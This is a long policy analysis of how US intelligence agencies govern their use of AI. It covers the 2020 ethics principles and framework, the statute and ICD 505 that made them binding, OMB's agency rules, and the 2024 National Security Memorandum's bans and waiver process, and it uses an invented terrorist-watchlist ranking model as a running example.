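# The US Intelligence Community's AI ethics principles and the National Security Memorandum on AI

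## The 2020 principles and ethics framework for US intelligence agencies

The Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community (the 2020 Principles) are six short statements about how US intelligence agencies should develop and use AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets policy for those agencies, released them on 23 July 2020 with the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework (the 2020 Ethics Framework), a longer guide made up mostly of questions. Both documents are advisory, but Congress, the Director of National Intelligence and two presidents have since added rules with more force, including President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024 (NSM-25), which President Trump rescinded in June 2026.

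On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that the new term covers whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page listed both the principles and the ethics framework under the new term.

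### The agencies and the rules that can bind them

The Intelligence Community (IC) is the group of 18 federal organisations that gather and analyse intelligence for foreign relations and national security. *Members of the IC*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists two independent agencies, ODNI and the CIA. Nine others, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, and the remaining seven, including the FBI, belong to other departments. Reports from 2020 give the total as 17 because the Space Force's intelligence arm joined later. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the community, oversees its budget and advises the president. But 16 of the 18 members, usually called "elements", are also under a cabinet department with its own policies.

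An AI tool that one of these elements uses for intelligence work will almost always run on a national security system. Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines that term to cover any information system whose function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, codebreaking and similar work for national security, the command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems that are critical to a military or intelligence mission, except routine payroll or personnel software, and systems under permanent protection because they hold classified information. The officials who oversee information security in ordinary agencies, chiefly the director of the White House budget office and the Secretary of Homeland Security, have little authority over national security systems. For the IC's most sensitive systems, Congress gave the DNI the budget director's power to set security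 standards. Rules on AI have been divided the same way, with one set for ordinary agencies and another for national security systems.

Rules for the IC also differ in legal force and in who can undo them. Statutes are the strongest, and a president cannot repeal or amend one alone, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. Presidential directives rank below statutes. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that a directive can have the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and that calling it an executive order or a memorandum makes little legal difference. A later president can generally revoke a directive at will, and Congress can cancel its effect where Congress had delegated the power.

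The DNI sets binding policy across the IC through Intelligence Community Directives. The DNI can revise or rescind these directives, which must be consistent with the president's orders. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page carries a notice that IC policies are under review for that consistency. Ethics guidance has the least authority, and the DNI can also change or withdraw it. An employee who ignores it breaks a rule only if a statute, order or directive makes the guidance binding.

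### The six principles

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* fits on a page. The first principle, to respect the law and act with integrity, has the firmest wording, committing the agencies to "fully comply" in their use of AI with legal authorities and with policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It arguably adds the least, since the agencies already had to obey the law, though it does add a promise to respect human dignity, rights and freedoms. The document doesn't define dignity, so officials could disagree in good faith about whether a given tool violates it.

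The second principle, on transparency and accountability, commits the agencies to "appropriate transparency" about their AI with the public and with their customers, the officials who read their reports. This commitment is limited by security, technology, and what law and policy allow an agency to release, so the public might be told nothing about a classified programme. The agencies also promise "mechanisms", which they will design themselves, to identify who is responsible for an AI and its outcomes.

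The third principle, objectivity and equity, is a single sentence committing the agencies to identify and mitigate bias. They did not set a level at which bias becomes unacceptable. The fourth, human-centred development and use, commits them to temper what the technology suggests with human judgment, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. The word "temper" is loose enough to cover an analyst who reads a whole file before deciding and, on a generous reading, one who approves a hundred of the system's recommendations an hour.

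The last two principles are more technical. The first commits agencies to developing and using best practices to make AI reliable, accurate and secure, and to limit an adversary's chances of influencing it, but it sets no error rate and requires no specific test. The second commits them to staying informed by science and technology by working with researchers across the IC and outside it. It doesn't specify how much contact is enough, so a standing panel of outside scientists would satisfy it, but attending a few conferences might too.

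The six principles were not new, as FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence* observed on the day of their release. ODNI had written them to be consistent with the Defense Department's own AI principles. According to a note at the foot of the text, they supplement an older code of professional ethics for the IC and do not modify or supersede laws, executive orders or policies. They are "general norms" that IC elements "should follow" in applying those authorities. The principles therefore cannot change what the law permits or forbids, but they can guide officials where the law leaves them a choice.

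### How the ethics framework works

Intelligence community data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and others drafted the framework, and John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, approved it along with the principles, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) is for anyone who buys, designs, builds, uses or manages AI, and for the lawyers and privacy officers who work with them. It has ten topics and 57 bullet points, many of which contain several questions.

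The topics roughly follow a system's life cycle. Before building anything, staff work out the purpose and its risks, including whether a method without AI would be safer. They then establish which laws, agreements and contracts govern the data, and where in the process a human must be involved. The next three topics, on development, are undesired bias, testing, and tracking versions as the model changes. Documentation and explainability cover what users and overseers will need to know. Periodic review and stewardship cover the years after launch, including who will eventually shut the system down.

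The framework does not treat all bias as a fault, because intelligence agencies deliberately skew their models towards foreign targets and away from information about US persons. It defines "undesired" bias as bias that could make analysis less valid or reliable, harm individuals, or affect civil liberties such as freedom from undue government intrusion on speech, religion, travel and privacy.

Almost every topic in the framework calls for records. Staff should write down what the AI is and isn't meant to do, where its data came from, how they tested it, the results, and how they checked for bias. An auditor should be able to tell which version was in use at any time.

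The ethics framework states at the top that it "is not a checklist" and that some of its concepts may not apply in every instance. Two later sentences are nonetheless worded as requirements. Every system "must be tested for accuracy" before deployment, and it "must be clear" beforehand who will maintain, monitor and decommission it. It is hard to know how binding these two requirements are, since the framework allows that parts of it may not apply.

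ODNI officials defended the format on a call with reporters, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). Ben Huebner, head of ODNI's civil liberties and privacy office, called the framework a tool that gives the IC a consistent approach, and said it did not answer every question. He expected further versions as the agencies learned more. Dean Souleles, ODNI's chief technology adviser, thought it "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts" for a technology the agencies were still learning to understand. Part of the difficulty, he said in remarks reported by FedScoop, is that a neural network's results are probabilistic. The same input does not always produce the same output, and an analyst has to understand the potential for error before basing a conclusion on the results.

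### An invented case: ranking people for a watchlist

Suppose an intelligence agency nominates people for a terrorist watchlist, and its analysts cannot keep up. (The agency, model and figures are invented.) The agency wants a model that scores and ranks people using travel records, earlier intelligence reports and public social media posts. A contractor will build the model and train it on the agency's past nominations. Some of the people it scores are US citizens. Because the tool serves an intelligence activity, it will run on a national security system.

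The questions on purpose are already useful because they require the team to estimate how false positives would affect the people under analysis. For example, a model might score one million people, 100 of whom are real threats. If it catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged people is a threat. A team that reported only "99 per cent accuracy" could easily miss this.

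Staff have to find out what authority or contract lets the agency collect the posts, whether the Privacy Act restricts their use, and whether joining them to travel records creates a new legal problem. A model trained on past nominations learns whom analysts nominated, which is not the same as who turned out to be dangerous. If analysts nominated too many people of one faith or nationality, the model will probably do so too. Social media posts add to the risk because a classifier can mislabel sarcasm, quotation and ordinary religious language as extremism, particularly in languages for which it has seen few examples. The definition of undesired bias covers both speech and religion, so the team would have to record this risk.

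A person placed on a watchlist can lose the ability to travel. For consequences this serious, one of the framework's questions is how the agency will ensure individual human involvement and accountability. Another is whether the accountable person brings biases of their own. An analyst who sees a model's score of 94 before opening a file may well read the file differently. If a senior official asks how the agency knows that someone is a threat, the analyst will need a better answer than the score, which may be difficult if the contractor treats its method as a trade secret. Under stewardship, the team has to say who will receive complaints about the model and whether that person has the authority to stop its use.

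Suppose the team answers these questions candidly. It writes that it expects about 10,000 false flags, that the model probably penalises some religious speech, that one analyst will confirm the scores in batches, and that it accepts these risks because the backlog is worse. Nothing in the framework would stop the launch, because no answer counts as failing. One of the questions is how much bias, and of what kind, the team is willing to accept. The closest thing to a test is whether the likely harms outweigh the likely benefits, and the people who want the tool make that judgment. The project would stop only if a lawyer found that a statute barred it or a manager read the file and refused to approve it.

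### The case against advice, and ODNI's reply

There is no penalty for ignoring the guidance. Staff are supposed to identify an accountable human, but the role isn't assigned to a specific office, and nobody outside the project has to approve the choice. The public can read the framework's questions, but agencies don't have to publish their answers. C4ISRNET noted at the time that the range of agencies and missions made it difficult to verify whether anyone was following the documents.

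Some evidence for the objection comes from the Defense Department, which has its own AI ethical principles and, unlike the 2020 framework, a named official responsible for carrying them out. Even so, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, recommended that this official define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum that discusses and resolves responsible-AI issues. The official's office had been supporting the effort since 2022. The review covered the department's programme, not the IC's, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if such basic matters were still unsettled there, it would be surprising if the 2020 framework, a set of questions with nobody in charge, had done better.

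ODNI held that judgment has to fit the mission. It noted that the IC could use AI for anything from basic business tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and it let the degree of human involvement depend on the assessed risk. When reporters asked how ODNI would verify compliance, Huebner pointed to the records, which lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could examine.

This seems a fair answer to anyone who wanted a single list of rules for every tool in 17 agencies. Requiring human sign-off makes sense for a watchlist but would be absurd for each sentence a voice-to-text program produces. The answer is weaker on the failure to specify who decides. An agency can leave open what the decision should be and still name the person who makes it, and Congress and the DNI later moved in that direction through a statute and the binding directive ICD 505. The records help only if an overseer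 with the power to act asks to see them.

The framework also leaves much to the temperament of whoever is judging. In 2020 Ratcliffe said that the IC could not develop AI without recognising and acting on its ethical implications. By mid-2026 he was director of the CIA, and *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted him as saying that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to be aggressive. The two statements are compatible, and an official could act on either without departing from the 2020 Principles.

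## How the principles became duties, and which officers answer for them

Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2022, requires the DNI to set policies on how the IC acquires, develops and uses AI, and to keep those policies consistent with the 2020 Principles and the 2020 Ethics Framework "or any successor guidance". The DNI's main policy under that section is Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), which assigns particular officers much of the work that the 2020 guidance had left unassigned.

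### What the statute fixes and what it leaves to the DNI

The statutory duty falls on the DNI and concerns policies, so an analyst who ignores the ethics framework does not break this law. A DNI would break it by issuing a policy that contradicted the guidance, such as one that let agencies deploy models without testing their accuracy. Less obvious contradictions would be hard to prove, because almost any honest answer to the framework's questions is acceptable.

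Section 3334m requires the DNI's policies to be consistent with some ethics guidance, but the words "or any successor guidance" let the DNI decide what that guidance contains. ODNI could replace the 2020 documents with stricter or looser ones without asking Congress. The section doesn't define a successor or require one to cover the same six principles. A DNI could drop the commitment on bias, issue the rest as successor guidance, and write policies consistent with it. It is less clear what would happen if a DNI withdrew the 2020 documents without replacing them. The statute cites them by title, so they would probably remain the standard, but a DNI's lawyers could argue that withdrawn guidance no longer constrains anyone.

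In December 2023, Congress gave the DNI a year to establish minimum policies. These had to include a shared vocabulary for AI, guidelines for evaluating models, documentation requirements for products the IC buys, and guidance on adapting models that another organisation has trained. The statute suggests that the evaluation guidelines could cover when to retrain or retire a model, how to enforce performance targets in contracts, what documents an auditor should receive, and when to test a model against deliberate attack. The DNI must review or revise each policy every year. Congress did not set accuracy or bias thresholds itself.

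In December 2025, the intelligence division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) made further amendments. Since 2022 the head of each IC element had been required to choose a senior official to lead its work on AI, and the Act made that official a chief AI officer (CAIO). It also extended the DNI's policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run in classified environments. The IC-wide CAIO, or another officer the DNI designates, must set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk. The Act sets no deadline for these standards, which must include benchmarks for performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness across common uses such as machine translation and object recognition.

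Those standards could become more important if agencies share AI systems. The IC's chief information officer has until December 2026 to identify commonly used AI systems that other elements could reuse, and element CAIOs must adopt policies for sharing the code and model weights. Sharing should save money, but a flaw in one agency's model could end up in several others.

### The rules for ordinary agencies, and where they stop

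The White House budget office (OMB) made the chief AI officer (CAIO) a standard post across the government in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave each agency 60 days to designate a CAIO and listed 21 responsibilities for the post. A CAIO advises the head of the agency, keeps an inventory of its AI uses, runs its programme for managing AI risk, and works with lawyers and procurement staff to prevent the use of AI that breaks the rules.

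M-24-10 concentrates on two categories of AI. AI is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation, and that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to critical services. AI is "safety-impacting" if it produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An appendix lists uses that agencies must presume belong to one of these categories.

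For both categories, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices or stop using the AI. They had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and monitor it after launch. Further duties for rights-impacting AI included checking for discrimination, notifying people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, giving them a human review. A CAIO could waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO could not delegate that decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

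Most of M-24-10 does not apply to intelligence work because of two exclusions. The broader one entirely exempts any AI used as a component of a national security system. A footnote cites the 2020 Principles as one example of the policies that govern those systems instead. OMB was therefore relying on advisory norms to cover some of what its own binding rules did not.

The narrower exclusion applies to IC elements and affects the AI they use outside national security systems, such as ordinary office software. They don't have to inventory their AI uses, list the most important ones in a public AI strategy, or follow the rules on rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, though OMB "encouraged" them to adopt the minimum practices. A summary table at the end also exempts them from sharing code and models. There is no exemption from designating a CAIO or publishing a compliance plan, but those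 duties fall on whole agencies. So an independent agency such as the CIA would have to meet them itself, while most other elements could rely on their parent department.

In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It kept CAIOs, inventories, compliance plans and the grounds for a waiver. It merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept much the same test of whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision. Agencies still have to test such systems, assess their impact and offer appeals when appropriate. They no longer have to notify everyone who receives an adverse decision or let people opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 also exempts small pilot programmes that the CAIO certifies, and tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate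 level".

Very little changed for the IC. M-25-21 still excludes national security systems, exempts IC elements from the minimum practices while encouraging them to comply anyway, and refers readers to the 2020 Principles.

### ICD 505 and its officers

Avril Haines, then DNI, signed ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025. That was 26 days after the statutory deadline for the minimum policies and three days before President Trump took office. The directive covers AI that IC elements develop, buy or use, with a few exceptions. For instance, most of it does not apply to a free public tool that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

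The directive requires the DNI to designate an IC-wide CAIO, who is the "accountable official" for carrying it out. Each element head must designate an element CAIO with the expertise for the job, the authority to speak for the element on AI, and an understanding of privacy, civil liberties and bias. The IC CAIO chairs a council of the element CAIOs and must consult it on certain matters. The council advises but has no vote on what an element does.

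Some of this structure existed before ICD 505 made it a standing requirement. MeriTalk (2024) reported that John Beieler, the DNI's top science and technology adviser, became the first IC CAIO a week after OMB released M-24-10. According to Federal News Network, he was soon leading a council of CAIOs from all 18 elements.

ICD 505's clause on safeguards most directly changes the status of the 2020 guidance, because an agency that disregards the guidance breaks a binding directive. Each element must develop safeguards for civil liberties and privacy in consultation with its own privacy official. These must include "at a minimum" adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics, such as the 2020 Principles and Ethics Framework "or successor documents".

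How much this adds depends on what it means to adhere to a list of questions. At the least, a team would have to work through the relevant questions and keep the records the framework calls for. The framework's two firmest sentences, on testing and maintenance, also become much harder to treat as optional. But a team that records a troubling answer and proceeds anyway has arguably still adhered to the framework.

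Other clauses are easier to check. Elements must perform an impact assessment on their AI, consistent with guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer and with NSM-25 and its companion, the 2024 AI Framework. They must enter every model in a central registry that people across the IC can search, unless an exemption keeps an entry separate. They must audit their AI "periodically", at intervals they choose. The IC CAIO must write guidance on using data about US persons to train and run models, and the elements must implement it.

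The IC CAIO must also build a risk management framework that includes at least the restrictions and minimum practices of NSM-25 and the 2024 AI Framework. Elements may waive a minimum practice but must report the waiver to the IC CAIO within three days, unless the IC CAIO directs otherwise. OMB allows ordinary agencies 30 days. The IC CAIO must make the waiver available to the civil liberties officer, but ICD 505 does not expressly give either officer the power to overturn it and does not require anyone to publish the waiver.

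ODNI amended ICD 505 after President Trump's first-day orders against federal diversity programmes. The amended directive describes the changes as technical, and they are narrow. The original had assigned the IC's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility to help ensure that AI complied with non-discrimination and accessibility law, and to help reduce unintended bias. The amendment removed every mention of that official but kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias, the clause on ethics guidance and every reference to NSM-25. The directive no longer assigns an officer specifically to check compliance with non-discrimination law, though the chief data officer and the civil liberties officer still work with the IC CAIO on bias.

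### Who would answer for the watchlist model

ICD 505 applies to the hypothetical model that ranks people for a terrorist watchlist, and it divides responsibility among several people. M-24-10 and M-25-21 do not apply, because the model belongs to an intelligence agency and runs on a national security system. In an ordinary agency, the model would probably be rights-impacting under M-24-10 and high-impact under M-25-21. The agency might object that the score only informs an analyst's decision, but that would be a weak argument because one analyst confirms the scores in batches.

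| Who | What they answer for under ICD 505 |
|---|---|
| The analyst | The nomination itself, since staff remain accountable for decisions they make with AI and must be able to reject its findings |
| The agency's CAIO | Oversight of the model until its removal, and a process for handling inaccurate or biased scores |
| The agency's head | The impact assessment, audits, registry entry and any waiver, and the choice of CAIO |
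| The IC CAIO | Carrying out the directive across the IC, including guidance on data about US persons |
| ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer | Guidance for impact assessments, and a report to the DNI at least once a year on AI oversight |

This improves on the 2020 arrangement, in which nobody outside the project had to see the team's answers. Under ICD 505, the team would have to consult the agency's privacy official, complete an impact assessment and get formal approval for the use. If the model later flagged an implausible number of people from one religious group, the agency's CAIO would have to answer for it.

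The arrangement also has weaknesses. The analyst is accountable for each nomination but may have no influence over the batch sizes that make careful review impossible. The agency's head, who presumably wants the backlog cleared, also appoints the CAIO who oversees the model. ICD 505 sets no maximum rate of false flags, and any rule strict enough to stop the project would have to come from the 2024 AI Framework or the IC CAIO's additions to it. The directive also does not require anyone to tell a wrongly flagged person about the model or to hear an appeal, so any right to notice or appeal would have to come from other law.

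Congress would get a partial view. The December 2025 Act requires the FBI director to notify several committees within 30 days of a material change to watchlist policy or procedure, including the procedure for adding people. It also requires annual reports, the last due in January 2028, on how many US persons are on the list and how many of them each agency nominated. Those figures would show a sudden rise in one agency's nominations. But the reports don't have to mention AI, and the FBI could reasonably decide that another agency's internal ranking tool doesn't change the procedure for adding names and so doesn't require notice.

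### What outsiders can learn about compliance

ICD 505 should produce much evidence about whether agencies follow it, but nearly all of it stays inside the IC. Each element audits its own AI, and the directive requires only that the element's own personnel be able to verify the results. Waivers go to the IC CAIO, and the civil liberties officer's report goes to the DNI.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a terrorist group might learn from a published waiver for the watchlist model which behaviour raises a score. But the IC could probably publish totals at little risk, such as the number of registered models, completed audits or waivers in force. M-24-10 required similar aggregate figures from the Defense Department, whose individual uses were exempt from the inventory.

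Inspectors general and GAO can look into these questions independently, and ODNI's civil liberties office could publish parts of its own reviews. This section does not cover what any of them has found about compliance with ICD 505.

The most visible doubt is about the top officer, the IC CAIO. Beieler's biography at ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes his time in the post in the past tense. In July 2026 Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was filling the post, and noted that it does not exist in statute. The December 2025 Act assigns work to the IC CAIO without creating the position, so the office depends on a directive that the DNI can revise. A House bill to establish the position in law left committee on 20 July 2026, according to the House Intelligence Committee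 (2026).

The statute would still bind the DNI during a vacancy, and the DNI could assign the testing standards to another officer. But ICD 505 would have no accountable official, and if an agency waived a safeguard on its watchlist model, no one would be in office to receive the report due within three days.

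## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and its rules on prohibited and high-impact AI

From 24 October 2024 until 5 June 2026, presidential rules banned US intelligence agencies from using AI for certain purposes and required specific safeguards for other risky uses. The 2020 Ethics Framework, by contrast, was a list of questions to which no answer counted as failing.

### Why the White House wrote the rules

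In Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden directed White House national security officials to write a separate memorandum. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, says the memorandum was to guide agencies in adopting AI and address how adversaries might use it. The result was NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It aimed to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, to use powerful models for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for the technology. Much of it concerned visas for skilled workers, computing power and protecting American AI companies from foreign spies.

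The detailed limits on agencies were in a companion document published the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 AI Framework). It was the counterpart to M-24-10, the budget office's rules for ordinary agencies, and it applied whenever an agency used AI as a component of a national security system. The framework was separate from the memorandum partly because it was easier to amend, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A committee of senior National Security Council officials could update the framework.

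The framework and M-24-10 together now nominally covered every federal use of AI, but M-24-10 exempted IC elements, so neither set binding safeguards for their ordinary office software. The framework also gave people outside the government no right to enforce it in court.

### What agencies could not do

The 2024 AI Framework prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of the following:

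- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of protected rights, such as free expression or association
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion
- infer a person's emotional state from data about them without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff
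- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on someone's immigration classification or entry to the country
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without adequately warning the reader
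- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The words "intent or purpose" made each ban depend on why an agency was using a system. An agency would have broken the rule by building a model to penalise members of one religion, but not if the model unintentionally had the same effect because of skewed training data. The framework defined neither "intent" nor "purpose", so it was unclear whether an agency that discovered the skew and kept using the model then intended the result. The test mattered less for uses such as making final immigration decisions, which an agency was very unlikely to automate by accident.

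Several of the bans were narrow. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected in Just Security to the word "solely" in the ban on profiling, because an agency can usually point to some factor besides a person's speech. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) added that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar limits in this way.

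Officials defended the list as a source of clarity. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the release, one official argued that agencies experiment less when they don't know what they are allowed to do. The objection to "solely" seems right, and this argument doesn't answer it. But if an agency avoided the ban by citing a second factor, its use of AI would often still have counted as high-impact and required all the corresponding safeguards.

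### What a high-impact use had to pass

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. They also had to presume that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including:

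- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job, immigration status or rights
- determining immigration classification or entry
- working with chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon
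- deploying malware that lets AI rewrite code, spread or damage infrastructure without human oversight
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

The list also included the uses that M-24-10 presumed to be risky, if they occurred in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. An existing Defense Department directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin applying minimum practices to high-impact uses. These began with a risk and impact assessment, which had to cover the system's purpose, why AI suited the task better than the alternatives, how the system might fail and the quality of the data. If the agency couldn't see a vendor's training data, it had to obtain an adequate description of it. An agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

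The team then had to test the system in realistic conditions, and failure was again a reason not to use it. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system evaluated it for the planned use and gave the results to the agency's AI governance board, a group of senior officials. The agency also had to look for harmful bias, including by checking whether the model was less accurate for some demographic groups. It had to train the operators, guard against them trusting the output too readily, and make clear who was accountable for decisions.

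Once the system was running, the agency had to keep testing it, review it periodically and deal with new risks. It also had to give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. But the framework set no maximum error rate or review interval, so each agency still largely decided what was good enough.

Further safeguards applied to AI whose output was a significant basis for decisions about federal personnel, such as hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal or medical diagnosis. Agencies had to consult the workforce as appropriate, tell people when AI had informed an adverse decision about their employment, and offer human review where practicable. Toomey pointed out that the rules did not require notice or redress for anyone else. Agencies would normally have told an analyst who lost access to classified information partly because of a model, but not a traveller flagged by a similar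 model.

### Waivers and the problem of self-policing

An agency's CAIO could waive minimum practices for a particular system. The CAIO first had to consult civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and explain in writing why following the practice would do more harm than good. A waiver was permitted only if the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* noted that waivers were not available for prohibited uses.

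A waiver lasted up to a year, and the CAIO could renew it. The CAIO could not delegate waiver decisions and had to report them to the agency's leadership immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The CAIO also had to review every waiver annually, and sooner if the system's circumstances changed significantly.

CSIS observed that this process greatly increased the power of CAIOs. Under the framework, they were also responsible for promoting AI, removing barriers to its responsible use and overseeing compliance. A CAIO who had promoted a system might therefore also decide whether to exempt it from a safeguard.

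Other critics shared the ACLU's concern. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security that it would be a problem if the IC ran the waiver process while "grading its own homework". Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser to the council, noted that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress, and suggested that officials from several agencies review high-impact operations together. Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, also objected that agencies would police themselves.

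On the White House press call, officials had pointed to existing checks. Agencies already had to accredit national security systems before using them, and a group of government lawyers was working to ensure that AI complied with the law. These checks are useful, but they are all inside the executive branch. So is the national security adviser, who would see every waiver but worked for a president who had just ordered agencies to adopt AI faster.

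### Inventories, oversight and training

Every year, each agency had to list its high-impact uses, including those under waiver, and send the inventory to the national security adviser. For each use, it had to describe the purpose, the expected benefits, the risks and how it was managing them. The 2024 AI Framework did not require anyone to publish these inventories, but the DNI had to publish the IC's total number of waivers each year and how many were active. Department heads had to keep public lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories they added, though part of a list could be classified.

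Privacy and civil liberties officers, or other oversight officials, had to report on their AI work at least once a year and publish the reports as far as secrecy and the law allowed. Agencies also had to set training requirements for staff, including the officials who approved AI systems. They had to adopt policies that identified who assessed risks, explained how to hold developers and users accountable, and covered the investigation of misuse. Whistleblower procedures had to let staff report AI that improperly harmed civil liberties, privacy or safety.

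Patel doubted that the public would learn much from this, since similar reports had often been sanitised. Outsiders could not tell which programmes came under the framework and which under M-24-10. After the release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that government secrecy could also hide how private companies' models worked once agencies adopted them.

Officials could reply that they had published the framework and most of NSM-25, and that the classified annex mainly addressed threats from adversaries. Publishing them let outsiders criticise the rules, but not check whether agencies followed them. If the DNI had reported 40 active waivers, a reader could not have known whether the waivers covered translation software or terrorist watchlists.

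### How much came from the 2020 Principles

The 2024 framework turned several ideas from 2020 into requirements. The 2020 Principles had committed agencies to mitigating bias, and the framework required them to compare a model's performance across demographic groups. The commitment to human judgment became a requirement for human oversight of high-impact uses, along with bans on automated immigration decisions and on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Agencies had also been asked to consider whether a system's harms outweighed its benefits, and the answer now determined whether they could use it.

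The framework was almost as general about transparency as the earlier principles. It did little with the principle about learning from science and technology beyond suggesting that oversight officials seek the views of academics, technologists and others. A footnote cited the 2020 Ethics Framework, but only as one of several sources of good practice that agencies were "encouraged" to draw on.

### The watchlist model under the 2024 rules

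The hypothetical model that ranks people for a terrorist watchlist would have counted as high-impact because its scores significantly influenced whom the agency classified as a suspected terrorist.

The team's candid answers would now have made it harder to comply. About 10,000 false flags for 90 real threats might be tolerable if each flag led only to a careful reading of someone's file. With batch approval, it would have been much harder to show that the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks, or that the agency had dealt with overreliance on the scores. The team also expected the model to penalise some religious speech, and would have had to reduce that bias. The agency could have hired more analysts and reduced the batches, or its CAIO could have waived a required practice on the grounds that the backlog made delay an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

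A change to the inputs could have made the model prohibited. If the agency had dropped the travel records and intelligence reports and ranked people only by their lawful religious or political posts, it would have been profiling them based solely on their exercise of protected rights. Restoring the travel records might have avoided the ban, even if they barely affected the scores. A feature that inferred anger from the posts would also have been prohibited unless the agency had a lawful and justified reason, and a counterterrorism agency would probably have claimed one.

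### The interim guidance on foundation models

Foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses, raised a separate legal problem. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The huge text datasets used to train commercial models include such information. If acquiring a model counted as collecting its training data, the procedures might apply to all of that data.

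The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), a four-page document by government lawyers, names the 2020 Principles among the policies that supplement the privacy rules. Savage reports in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans’ private data* that the White House withheld the guidance when it released NSM-25, then published it in November 2024 after inquiries from the New York Times.

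Under the guidance, acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data, but it might if the agency can access the data in its original form and has the authority and intent to do so. Joshua Geltzer, the National Security Council's top legal adviser, told Savage that the lawyers had worried about severely inhibiting experiments with the technology.

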